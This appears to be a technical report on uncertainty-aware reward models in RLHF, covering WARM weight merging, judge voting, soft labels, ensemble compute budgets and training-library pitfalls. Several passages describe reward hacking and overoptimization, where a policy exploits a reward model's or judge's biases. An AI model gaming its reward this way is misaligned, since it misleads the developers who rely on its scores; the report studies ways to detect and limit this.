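| Llama 2, 2023 | Human comparisons | Two, with different jobs | Raters' strength of preference | Margin in reward-model training |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Human comparisons | Number not stated | Raters' strength of preference | Which comparisons Meta keeps |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Human feedback | Several merged, number not stated | None after merging | Nothing |
| Qwen3, 2025 | Human preferences | One scalar model, plus a judge for answers with references | None described | Nothing |
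| GLM-4.5, 2025 | Human and AI feedback | Scalar model and AI judge | None described | Nothing |
| Magistral, 2025 | None, only checkable tasks | None | None | Nothing |
| OLMo 3, 2025 | Grades from a language model | One judge | None described | Nothing |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2025 | Comparisons by a language model | One generative judge | None described | Nothing |
| Kimi models | Rubric grades | The model itself | None described | Nothing |
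| Mellum 2, 2026 | None, only checkable tasks | None | None | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Rubric grades | The policy itself | None described | Nothing |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | Not described | Not described | Not described | Unknown |

### How WARM merges reward models

Gemma 3's reward models come from *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), a method developed at Google DeepMind (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). An ensemble of six reward models has to score every answer six times during policy training. WARM also trains six, but first averages their weights into one model, which scores each answer once.

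1. The developer starts from one pretrained language model and trains a scoring layer with everything else frozen, so that all the members begin with the same sensible scoring layer.
2. Each member gets slightly different conditions: another order of the comparisons, another learning rate, another dropout rate. Members can also start from different checkpoints, saved while the language model was learning from example answers.
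3. Each member trains on the same set of comparisons.
4. The developer averages the members' parameters, number by number, into a single network of the original size.

Averaging two neural networks usually ruins both if they were trained from scratch. It works here because shared pretraining keeps the members close together. Ramé and colleagues checked that a merged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

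When the members are close enough, the merged model's score is also approximately the mean of their scores. The team tested this with small reward models that ranked summaries of Reddit posts. On 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other language models, merging two reward models gave accuracies within one percentage point of those from averaging their scores. All the accuracies were around 76%.

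The difference was clearer when the team reversed 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did, and it ranked unfamiliar summaries slightly better. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features of the text and the second turns them into a score. If a proportion p of training runs learn a feature, averaging the scores gives it a weight of p, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight of p² because both layers shrink it by a factor of p.

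For example, 90% of runs might learn that accurate summaries are good, and 20% might pick up a quirk from mislabelled examples. Averaging scores gives these features weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Averaging parameters gives 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20 to 1, so the merged model relies much more on what most runs learned.

### Why a merged model cannot replace the disagreement

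The squaring can look like an uncertainty penalty. In the earlier example, eight of ten reward models scored a suspect answer 3, two scored it −1, and all ten scored a plain answer 2. Averaging preferred the suspect answer because its mean was 2.2. We can use the simplified network to calculate what merging the ten models would do, but the result depends on why they disagree.

Suppose all ten would score the suspect answer −1 on its content, but eight add 4 points because they have learned to reward bold type. The merged score is −1 + 0.8² × 4, or 1.56, which is below 2, so merging ranks the plain answer higher. In this case, merging has the same effect as subtracting a quarter of the variance from the mean.

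Now suppose that all ten models would give the suspect answer 3 for its fluent style, but two of them subtract 4 points because they have learned to detect invented citations. The individual scores are the same as before, but the merged score is now 3 − 0.2² × 4, or 2.84, which is well above both the plain answer's score and the original mean. The two models that detect invented citations lower the merged score by only 0.16 points.

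A penalty on the ensemble's variance would lower the suspect answer's reward by the same amount in both cases. Merging lowers it in one case and raises it in the other, because merging discounts what only a few runs learned, whether it is spurious or valid. The developer sees only the merged reward, 1.56 or 2.84, which doesn't show that the members disagreed. The developer could also keep and run the original ten models, but that would bring back the overhead WARM was designed to avoid.

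Ramé and colleagues list as a limitation that a merged model, unlike an ensemble, cannot factor its members' disagreement into the reward. They also note that an ensemble can combine models with different architectures and pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues had found different pretraining to be the most valuable kind of diversity, because reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers. WARM can't use it, since merging requires shared pretraining. Ramé and colleagues also point out that if every member scores long summaries higher, the merged model probably will too.

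However, the WARM paper cites another of Eisenstein's results, that simply averaging an ensemble's scores often worked about as well as rules that included uncertainty. If that holds generally, a lab that merges its reward models loses little in practice when it can no longer measure their disagreement.

### How well WARM worked

All the experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large language model, labelled the comparisons in place of human raters. The reward models were much smaller PaLM models.

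In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other selection method the team tried won more than half its comparisons against a merge of six reward models.

The better-known result comes from reinforcement learning. The team trained one policy for 3,500 steps with a merge of six reward models and another for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. PaLM-L rated the first policy's summaries better than the second's 79.4% of the time, and better than the starting model's 99.8% of the time.

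The team also tracked scores from a larger control reward model that was not used in training. When a single reward model guided the policy, the control score rose and then collapsed, as is usual in overoptimization. Merging more reward models, up to six, delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Merging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. The best KL penalty was also weaker for policies trained with WARM than for those trained with a single reward model, because the WARM policies could move further from the starting model before quality fell.

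These results are good evidence for merging reward models instead of using one, but they are less informative about how merging compares with an uncertainty-aware ensemble. The team limited its ensembles to two members for computational reasons and averaged their scores without penalizing disagreement. The two-member merge did better than the two-member average during reinforcement learning, but nobody compared the six-member merge with six separate models and a variance penalty.

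The final win rates also depend on the judge, PaLM-L, which had supplied the labelling method for the reward models. If PaLM-L unduly favours some style of summary, the reward models can learn that bias, the policy can exploit it, and the win rate will rise even if the summaries are no better. Merging does not correct that kind of error, and neither would an ensemble trained on the same labels.

### What Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 disclose

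The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* covers its reward stage in two short paragraphs. Google first trained Gemma 3 on the outputs of a larger teacher model, then ran reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of WARM and two related DeepMind methods, BOND and WARP. The rewards came from merged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from known answers to mathematics problems. Google does not say how many reward models it merged or how it improved WARM.

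This is good evidence that a method from reward-model research reached a widely used model about 14 months after publication, but it doesn't show how much the method helped. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, while its predecessor of the same size scored 1220. Google credits a new post-training recipe with large gains in chat, mathematics and other abilities. But the recipe changed several things at once, and the pretrained model was also new. Google's experiments on individual design choices covered architecture, the teacher model and vision, but not the rewards.

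Like Gemma 3, Llama 3 used merging. Meta's report describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings at each stage of post-training, including the reward model. Two large developers have therefore reported training several reward models and keeping only the average. Before averaging, both had models they could have used to estimate uncertainty.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not say whether Google still uses WARM. It describes the approach to post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers, so continued use is plausible. But the report names no reward model, merging method or source of reward. It repeats the Gemma 3 report's paragraph on data filtering almost word for word and omits the two on training techniques and rewards. A reader on the report's Hugging Face page complained of "almost no disclosure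 of any detail, unlike Gemma 3's technical report".

Even if Google still uses WARM, merging does not make a reward model uncertainty-aware, because it leaves no estimate of reliability for training to act on. It does address the same problem. Part of a reward model's epistemic error comes from chance variation between training runs, and averaging over runs reduces that part directly. A lab that wants fewer errors and has no plans to act on error bars might reasonably prefer merging.

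### Votes among judge samples

Generative judges are another possible source of information about uncertainty. A judge that writes out its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same answer, so a developer can sample several judgements and combine them. In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek described doing something like this for open-ended questions, using the voting results of the model's own evaluations as feedback.

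Voting reduces random error. If a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority of five judgements is right about 94% of the time. Voting only helps, though, if the judge is right more often than wrong. If the policy has found a style that misleads the judge, so that each judgement is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right about 16% of the time. Voting then makes the reward more consistently wrong, and reward hacking tends to create these cases.

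A 3–2 vote suggests more doubt than a 5–0 vote. If the developer passes only the winner or the average grade to training, the developer discards that information, as happens when an ensemble's scores are averaged. Lowering the reward after a split vote, dropping the pair or sending it to human raters would meet the definition of uncertainty-aware.

The estimate would have limits even then. All five judgements come from the same parameters, so their disagreement reflects only one model's uncertainty. If that model has confidently learned something false, all five judgements will repeat the error. Ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed have the same problem, but it is more severe here because the five judgements share even the seed.

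In a 2025 paper on generative reward models, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University went beyond plain voting. They trained a second model to predict whether each sampled judgement was sound, and counted only the judgements it rated highest. This is very close to an uncertainty-aware reward model, since it estimates how trustworthy each judgement is and changes the final score accordingly. It would be the strongest available counterexample if DeepSeek had used it to train a released model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative judge for the tasks where such filtering would apply, but its account of the judge mentions neither the second model nor repeated sampling.

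### Soft preference labels

Labels can also carry uncertainty. An ordinary comparison records that answer A beat answer B, while a soft label records a probability, such as 60%, that A is better.

Anthropic used soft labels in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method it later said it used to train its Claude models. It asked a language model which of two answers better followed a written principle and used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer as the label. When the model reasoned step by step first, these probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

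With a soft label of q, the training penalty becomes

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p),

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that A wins. The penalty is lowest when p equals q. For a label of 60%, this means a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An ordinary label has no such stopping point, because widening the gap always lowers the penalty a little further.

The difference matters because preference tuning raises the favoured answer's odds exponentially with the score gap. With two answers and a β of 0.5, a gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 2.25, while a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 400. Soft labels can therefore keep an overconfident reward model from moving the policy too far on weak evidence, which is much of what an uncertainty penalty is meant to do.

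Probabilistic labels still don't meet the definition. The probability describes a comparison in the training data, and the policy will mostly write answers that aren't in that data. The trained reward model still gives a Welsh contract a single score, as it would with ordinary labels. A label of 60% also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into one number.

Capping the labels removes more of the differences between them. With a 60% cap, a judge that was 99% sure and one that was 65% sure both produce a label of 60%. The reward model becomes less confident about every comparison, largely regardless of whether the comparison warrants it.

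### Publications by company researchers

The people who train production models know about uncertainty estimates, so lack of awareness doesn't explain why uncertainty-aware reward models rarely reach production. Staff at Google DeepMind, ByteDance, Xiaohongshu and Meituan have co-written papers on uncertainty in reward models or closely related ideas.

Google's case is the most informative because its research and product can be compared. In 2023, Eisenstein's team tested ensembles with and without an uncertainty adjustment. The WARM paper followed a few weeks later, cited the finding that the adjustment often added little, and proposed merging as an alternative that needs less compute. Gemma 3 uses the merged version. This sequence is consistent with Google having considered uncertainty penalties and preferred merging, but the Gemma 3 report gives no reason for the choice, and a different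 team may have made it.

For the other three companies, the only public evidence is the papers. A paper by a company's staff shows that someone there had the time and computing power to try a method. Many methods that company researchers publish never reach a product, and companies also use some methods in products without publishing them.

The idea is as old as RLHF. The 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind that introduced the modern form of the method averaged the predictions of several reward models, as Ramé and colleagues note. It also used disagreement among these models to choose which comparisons to show to people. Its policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, and its reward models were tiny by today's standards.

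### What the silence of closed labs shows

The strongest evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights, because they also tend to publish their training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (for Gemini) say much less about the reward stage of their leading systems. Their public documents mostly cover the models' capabilities and safety test results.

If a lab's report doesn't mention the method, that is stronger evidence that the lab doesn't use it when the lab would have been likely to mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that one lab in five uses an uncertainty estimate. If labs that use one would mention it in a brief report only a quarter of the time, its omission from a brief report lowers the probability that the lab uses one from 20% to about 16%. If they would mention it in a detailed report nine times in ten, its omission from a detailed report lowers the probability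 to about 2%.

Gemma shows why the first figure is the better guide to short reports. Google mentions its merged reward models in only two sentences of the Gemma 3 report. If Google had published only the Gemma 4 report, outsiders could not know it had ever used them. A closed lab could penalize uncertain scores, or send uncertain comparisons to human raters, without disclosing it. Choosing comparisons this way would be especially easy to miss because it happens during data collection and doesn't change the training algorithm.

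Explicit descriptions are stronger evidence. DeepSeek states that it dropped scalar reward models for V4, which rules out an ensemble of them in that model's reinforcement learning. Magistral and Mellum 2 had no learned reward model, so there was no reward-model uncertainty to estimate. These cases show that several developers that explained where their rewards came from had either left out learned scores or replaced them with judges, but they don't show that no lab uses uncertainty.

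Closed labs could be more or less likely than open ones to use uncertainty-aware reward models. Their larger budgets for computing and human labels make an ensemble easier to afford and wasted labels more expensive, but they also have more users, whose feedback could reveal reward hacking without an uncertainty estimate. Public documents don't show which of these matters more, so the practice of open-weight developers is only a rough guide to what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

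## The explanation from cost: it takes too much compute

Labs may find that uncertainty estimates take too much compute. Pan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that ensembles "incur prohibitive computational overhead" in online training, where the reward model has to score new answers from the policy at every step. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) called full ensembles "incredibly costly" and infeasible for sufficiently large models.

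Limited compute has restricted some of the research on these models. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test an ensemble of three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models in PPO because they would have had to load all three during training. *RewardUQ* used language models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the adapter and dropout methods because those needed more compute.

Pan and colleagues give no timings for the overhead they call prohibitive. They cite earlier papers instead, including one by Coste and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning several reward models as "relatively inexpensive". But Coste's team was comparing fine-tuning five copies of a small model with pretraining a larger one, while Pan's team was concerned with running the copies during policy training. A lab that uses an ensemble has to train the members, hold them in memory and score every sampled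 answer with each one, and these steps differ greatly in the compute and memory they need.

### Training the members

*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) gives timings for a small pipeline that scored a fixed set of answers and then trained a policy with DPO. Training the reward model took 2 hours 26 minutes, scoring took 27 minutes and DPO took 6 hours 56 minutes. Training five reward models and scoring the answers with each, one after another, would raise the total from 9 hours 49 minutes to 21 hours 21 minutes.

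Doubling the length of a project matters to a small team, but a large lab can train the ensemble's members in parallel, and only has to do so once for each new version of the reward model. The ensemble also doesn't need to be large. Coste's team saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four, but little from four to five.

### Holding them in memory

A reward model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 GB for its weights. Five such models need 80 GB, which would fill an 80 GB GPU and leave no memory for running them.

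The rest of the training run needs much more memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and two for a frozen one, because the optimizer stores other numbers alongside each weight it trains. PPO trains the policy and a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward, and also keeps a frozen reference model and a frozen reward model. GRPO has no critic. The totals below assume that every model has 8 billion parameters.

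| Algorithm | With one reward model | With five | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 320 GB | 384 GB | 20% |
| GRPO | 176 GB | 240 GB | 36% |

These figures leave out the memory for intermediate results and for answers in progress, so the true percentages are lower. Counted the same way, the two extra reward models that Zhang's team couldn't load would have added 28 GB to about 280 GB. An extra 10% can stop an experiment that already fills the available GPUs, but a lab that can add another GPU could still run it.

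Memory is a bigger obstacle when the ensemble's members are being trained. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes an ensemble of policies that supply their own rewards, and recommends only two members. With a fixed number of sampled answers, larger ensembles multiplied memory use for marginal gains. The reward models in an ordinary ensemble are frozen during policy training, so each needs about a ninth as much memory as a model being trained.

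### Scoring every answer

Scoring is the cost that recurs at every step. How much it matters depends mostly on how long the policy takes to write its answers, and the following budget shows why. It rests on these assumptions:

- The policy, the reference model and each reward model have 8 billion parameters.
- A model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, which is a word or part of a word, and about six to learn from one.
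- The lab uses GRPO. The policy writes each answer and learns from it once, and the reference model and every reward model read it once.
- Prompts are short enough to ignore.

If one reward model takes one unit of time to process all the answers in a training step, the reference model also takes one unit, and learning takes three. Generating the answers requires as much arithmetic as running one reward model on them, but it takes more than one unit of time on real hardware.

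A reward model can process all 2,000 tokens of an answer at once, but the policy has to write them one at a time, and the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights from memory for each token. On a GPU that reads 3.2 terabytes per second and sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the answer takes at least 10 seconds to write and 0.08 seconds to score. The GPU can write several answers together and use each reading of the weights for all of them. Writing then takes about 12 times as long as scoring with 10 answers at a time, and only slightly longer than scoring with 100. Long answers make large batches harder, because the policy keeps a growing record of each answer in memory and fewer records fit. The longest answer can also delay the whole batch.

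If generation takes G units, a training step takes G + 5 units with one reward model and G + 9 units with five run one after another.

| Generation time (G) | Step with one reward model | Step with five | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 40% |
| 10 | 15 | 19 | 27% |
| 50 | 55 | 59 | 7% |

The increase is smaller still if the reward models read less text than the policy writes. Suppose a reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, and the reward models read only the answer. Five reward models then add about 5% to the step's compute, even when G is 1. If they read the reasoning too, but the policy and its reference model have 80 billion parameters each, they add about 8%.

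Extra reward models increase total compute by the largest proportion when there is no learning step. In best-of-n sampling, which only generates and scores responses, going from one reward model to five triples the total if generating a response takes as much compute as scoring it once (G = 1), and adds 36% if it takes ten times as much (G = 10). The increase is larger still for search methods that score many partial answers, where *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that even moderate compute per score can become a major bottleneck.

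The same survey found that generative judges can be about five times slower than scalar reward models when compared under relatively similar conditions. Developers that use such judges, including Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, have therefore accepted a scoring method that could take about as much compute as a five-member ensemble. That much compute is not prohibitive, and a lab would probably use it if it expected a large enough benefit.

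### Estimators that need one pass

The budget so far covers several separate reward models, but some uncertainty estimators need only one. Ahmed's team trained a reward model with three linear heads on a shared language model and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared it with an ensemble of three separate reward models, using 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models for both and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In PPO runs long enough to produce overoptimization, the two designs reached similar gold scores, and the multi-head model did better than a single ordinary reward model. Training the ensemble took nine passes through the data, three for each model, while the multi-head model needed only one.

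The storage savings are just as large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten reward heads on one copy of Gemma 2B took up 9.34 GB on disk, about the same as a single reward model. Ten separate reward models would take up roughly 90 GB.

A Bayesian linear head also takes very little compute to run. Hahami and colleagues note that it needs one pass through the language model and then one matrix-vector multiplication. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries and the multiplication takes about 34 million operations. Reading a 2,000-token answer with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 trillion operations, roughly a million times as many. The quantile head that Pan's team proposes also works from a single pass, and they describe its overhead as negligible.

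Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used much larger heads in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They attached an ensemble of 100 members to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters to choose which comparisons to show raters. Each member adds the outputs of two small neural networks. One keeps its random starting weights, which helps the members stay different, and the other learns from the comparisons. The language model stays frozen while these networks train, so the developer can calculate each embedding once and use it for all 100 members.

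Asghari's team says the heads increase the number of parameters by "well under 5%". The layer sizes they list suggest about 6%, if the embedding has 3,584 numbers, as in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The percentage increase in compute is smaller than either figure, because the heads run once per answer while the language model runs on every token. All 100 heads together need about 1.1 billion operations to score an answer, and the language model needs about 18 billion for a single token.

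These are calculated estimates, and real software can be slower. *POETS* (2026) measured a related design, an ensemble of policies that share most of their layers and each imply a different reward function. The ensemble increased total compute by 7.7%. Writing 32 answers of up to 2,048 tokens took 81.1 seconds regardless of the number of members, because one averaged policy wrote all the answers. Performance improved with more members up to about eight.

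Compute may therefore explain why labs don't use full ensembles, especially for best-of-n sampling. But a Bayesian head or a set of small heads takes little compute, so compute can explain why labs don't use these methods only if their uncertainty estimates are too poor to be useful.

### Whether cheap members disagree where it matters

An ensemble is useful for training only if its members disagree about the answers that mislead the reward model. Even 100 heads that share an embedding will all miss whatever the embedding leaves out.

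The direct evidence is mixed. The result from Ahmed's team favours heads that need little compute, but it comes from small models and one set of instructions. Matching a full ensemble is also a modest standard when all its members start from the same pretrained model. Ahmed's team cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which linear heads on a shared model improved calibration, but the heads' disagreement was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. That study used summarization, and Ahmed's team suggests that its own more varied instructions may explain the difference.

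Zhang's team tested LoRA adapters as a middle option between separate reward models and linear heads. In best-of-n sampling with three members, the adapters did as well as three separate models, and both did better than linear heads. In PPO, where the separate models wouldn't fit, the adapters did best. This suggests that it helps to let each member process the text slightly differently. But these runs used the average of the members' scores, so they show that adapters make the average more accurate, not that the members' disagreement identifies bad scores.

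*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree when they share part of their training. The members are language models that predict the next token. Combining their predictions usually gives a better prediction than the average member makes, and the size of the improvement depends on how much the members disagree. The paper calls the error that combining removes "visible" and the error that remains "invisible". The invisible error includes the mistakes that all members share.

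The visible part shrank predictably the longer the members trained together before separating. The paper concludes that LoRA ensembles, and other methods that create variations on one nearly finished model, are significantly less diverse than ensembles trained separately from the start. If this also holds for reward models, it applies to nearly every design above. Even the five "full" reward models in the budget would normally share all their pretraining and separate only for fine-tuning.

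This supports a stronger version of the explanation. Ensembles with separately pretrained members are the most likely to disagree usefully, as Eisenstein's team also found, but pretraining five language models takes far more compute than anything in the budget above. A lab could reasonably conclude that the only estimates strong enough to use take too much compute. This argument is weakened by the fact that nobody has shown how much disagreement a reward model needs. Adapters or small heads might miss many errors and still catch enough to justify the near-zero compute they add.

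### Five small reward models or one large one

The compute needed for an ensemble of five reward models could instead be used for one model five times larger. Five models with 8 billion parameters each and one with 40 billion both need 80 GB for their weights. They also take about the same number of operations to score an answer, and to train if they use the same comparisons. A fair test would check whether the ensemble produces a better policy than the single large model, but no published study seems to have made this comparison for reward models.

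Coste's team tested ensembles of reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and found that ensembles helped at every size. In a test with the largest models and noisy labels, PPO policies trained on an ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement among its members, beat policies trained on a single member 63% of the time. But the ensemble had five times as many parameters as the single model. The team argued for ensembles over larger reward models because a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model, which is very expensive to create, but large labs often have one already.

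Other results suggest that it is hard to do better than using a larger reward model. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), a 1-billion-parameter reward model that graded the steps of mathematical solutions showed severe reward hacking, while a 3-billion-parameter version largely avoided it without an uncertainty estimate.

In their helpfulness experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues varied both the size of the reward models and the rule for combining their scores, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. With the smallest reward models and the best KL weight tested, policies scored 1.50 when trained on the ensemble's average and 1.59 when trained on the average minus one standard deviation. With the middle size, which has about 3.5 times as many parameters, policies trained on the average scored 2.20. Making the reward models larger helped much more than penalizing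 their disagreement, though both sides of this comparison used ensembles.

For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single larger models, keeping the total number of parameters and the amount of training data fixed. Ensembles became more competitive as the total number of parameters grew. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part of the error by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so an ensemble can remove a greater share of the remaining error when the models are larger. This is encouraging for ensembles at production scale, but the members in that family were trained separately from the start, unlike the reward models in a typical ensemble.

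But a lab could have both size and uncertainty estimates by training the 40-billion-parameter reward model and adding a Bayesian head, which takes almost no extra compute. A trained reward model also suited this head as a starting point in *RewardUQ*'s tests. The returns diminished as the models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models, so the uncertainty estimates might be less useful than hoped at 40 billion parameters.

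## The explanation from engineering: it is hard to build and keep working

The engineering explanation is that uncertainty-aware reward models are harder to build and maintain than they look. A Bayesian head or a set of small heads takes almost no extra compute, but someone has to write the code, tune it, and check it again whenever the reward model, the policy or the training algorithm changes. Most training code is written to handle one number per answer, and most mistakes in an uncertainty estimate don't cause a crash, so training continues with the wrong penalty.

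### What the open training libraries accept

Teams that don't write their own training code use open-source libraries. The best known is TRL, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of the first stable version, compares nine such libraries. TRL has by far the most downloads, at 3 million a month, and offers more than 75 training methods.

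A TRL user supplies one or more reward functions, short programs that score the policy's answers. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual from around version 1.6, each function must return a list of ordinary numbers, one per answer. If there are several functions, TRL adds up their results, with weights if the user sets them. The user can also name a trained reward model, which TRL loads with a single output. None of the settings in the manual accepts a variance, an interval or an ensemble. TRL logs a "reward standard deviation", but this measures how much scores differ between answers, not how much several reward models' scores differ for one answer.

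TRL's tool for training reward models has the same limit. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* explains that users can change every option for loading the model except the number of outputs, which TRL sets to one. A multi-head ensemble or a mean-variance head therefore needs custom code. The tool also turns dropout off by default, but Monte Carlo dropout needs it on.

Other libraries also let users plug in their own scoring code:

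- verl, which developers have tested on models with 671 billion parameters, runs a scoring function supplied by the user and otherwise falls back on a default, as described in verl's *Reward Loop*.
- verl-omni, a separate project, includes a function that sends an output to an external scoring service and returns a record with a "score" entry, as verl-omni's *Reward Interface* describes. Users can combine several reward functions by weight.
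- The example in swift's *reward model* guide returns a list of numbers, as in TRL.
- OpenRLHF accepts custom reward functions too. Its default mode, in which the policy writes one answer per prompt, is meant for "99% of use cases".
- Nvidia's NeMo-RL, which reached version 0.6.0 in April 2026, added a method for combining several rewards that March. Nvidia used the library to train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

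A reward function that returns a single number can still account for uncertainty, because it can run any code. For example, it can score an answer with five reward models and subtract a penalty for their disagreement, which takes a few lines of code. Filtering a fixed dataset and choosing comparisons for raters are easier still, because both happen outside policy training. It is harder to implement methods that need the uncertainty later in the calculation, such as UARM's reweighted advantages or the variance-scaled KL penalty that Banerjee and colleagues proposed. TRL calculates the advantages and the KL penalty after the reward function returns its score, so a team would have to modify the trainer.

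The missing option therefore doesn't explain well why developers don't use the simplest penalty. A large lab with its own training code isn't bound by these libraries anyway. The stronger engineering argument concerns what can go wrong after a team has written those few lines.

### Members with different zero points

Ensemble members can settle on different zero points, which makes them seem to disagree when they don't. If member A scores two answers 1 and 0, and member B scores them 6 and 5, the standard deviation for the first answer is 3.5, although both members prefer that answer by one point.

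Offsets like this can also hide real disagreement. Suppose A scores a third answer 2 and B scores it 5. A ranks this answer above the first one and B ranks it below, but the standard deviation is only 2.1, so a penalty on the spread would favour the answer that the members disagree about. Taking the lowest score is no better, because A gives the lower score to all three answers and the team would run both models but use only A's scores.

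The remedy is the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues put on each pair's summed scores,

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers and η is a small constant. With η at 0.01, the value that Hugging Face recommends, the extra penalty is 0.01 for A's pair of scores and 1.21 for B's. The ordinary penalty is 0.31 for both. Training can remove B's extra penalty by lowering both of its scores by 5.5, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

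TRL includes this term but leaves it off by default. That is reasonable for a single reward model, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any constant offset. But a developer who trains five reward models with the default settings and then computes the variance of their scores could get a meaningless number without any warning.

Centring also applies only to prompts in the training data. On an unfamiliar prompt, each member's average score is an extrapolation, and the offsets can return. A team using GRPO could subtract each member's average score over the group of answers before measuring the spread. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the first two answers and 0.9 for the third, which puts them in the right order.

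### Too few members to measure a spread

Even without offsets, five scores are a very small sample for estimating a variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of members. At K = 5 this is the 71% mentioned earlier. If the true variance for an answer is 1, about 95% of estimates will fall between 0.12 and 2.8.

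An ensemble of five reward models often estimates variance too imprecisely to show which of two answers has the more uncertain score. If one answer has twice the true variance of the other and the two estimates are independent, the ensemble will put them in the wrong order about 26% of the time.

Scoring the answers again doesn't help, because the same five models return the same five scores. Training can also exploit the error. Because the policy gains from a low penalty, training pushes it towards answers on which the five models happen to agree, even if a larger ensemble would not.

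Reducing the relative error of the variance estimate to 20% would take 51 ensemble members. Training that many full reward models is impractical, but training that many small heads is easy. The 100 heads used by Asghari and colleagues would have an error of about 14% if they behaved like independent draws. A Bayesian head computes its variance from a formula, so it has no such sampling error. Both kinds of head still miss uncertainty about the shared embedding, so a team has to choose between a few full models, which give a noisy estimate of more of the uncertainty, and heads, which give a precise estimate of less of it.

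### Setting the strength of the penalty

Someone also has to choose λ, the weight of the uncertainty penalty. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so it may change when the reward model is retrained. If the new model's scores are spread twice as widely, the variance is four times as large, and λ has to be halved to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

A team has to find λ by trial and error, and a proper trial means training a policy. Hahami and colleagues set λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight. This would avoid the search, but it doesn't suit current practice. TRL's version of GRPO sets β to zero by default, which leaves λ undefined. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 for its reasoning model R1, which would make λ 500.

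GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so whatever penalty the team chooses disappears if it is the same for every answer in the group. Suppose a prompt asks for a contract in Welsh, and the reward model's uncertainty is equally high for all eight sampled answers. The penalty lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it, and the policy trains on the prompt at full strength despite the uncertainty.

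GRPO's other step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, can have the opposite effect and make a trivial penalty very large. Suppose four answers all score 2.0, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the team subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each score. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the fourth. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 doesn't change them, because the differences between the rewards and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. With only five ensemble members, the difference between uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3 could easily be noise.

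TRL has settings that avoid the second problem. A user can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not divide at all, in which case small differences stay small. Neither setting restores a penalty that the whole group shares.

Another mistake is easy to make when the variance penalty is a separate reward function. TRL can log each reward function separately, so a developer might use one for the ensemble's average score and another for minus its variance, with λ as the weight of the second. By default, TRL adds the weighted rewards and then rescales the total, which gives the intended result. Users can instead set it to rescale each reward within the group before adding them, which does not. This option comes from *GDPO*, a paper on training with several rewards, which showed that GRPO's usual rescaling can give quite different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

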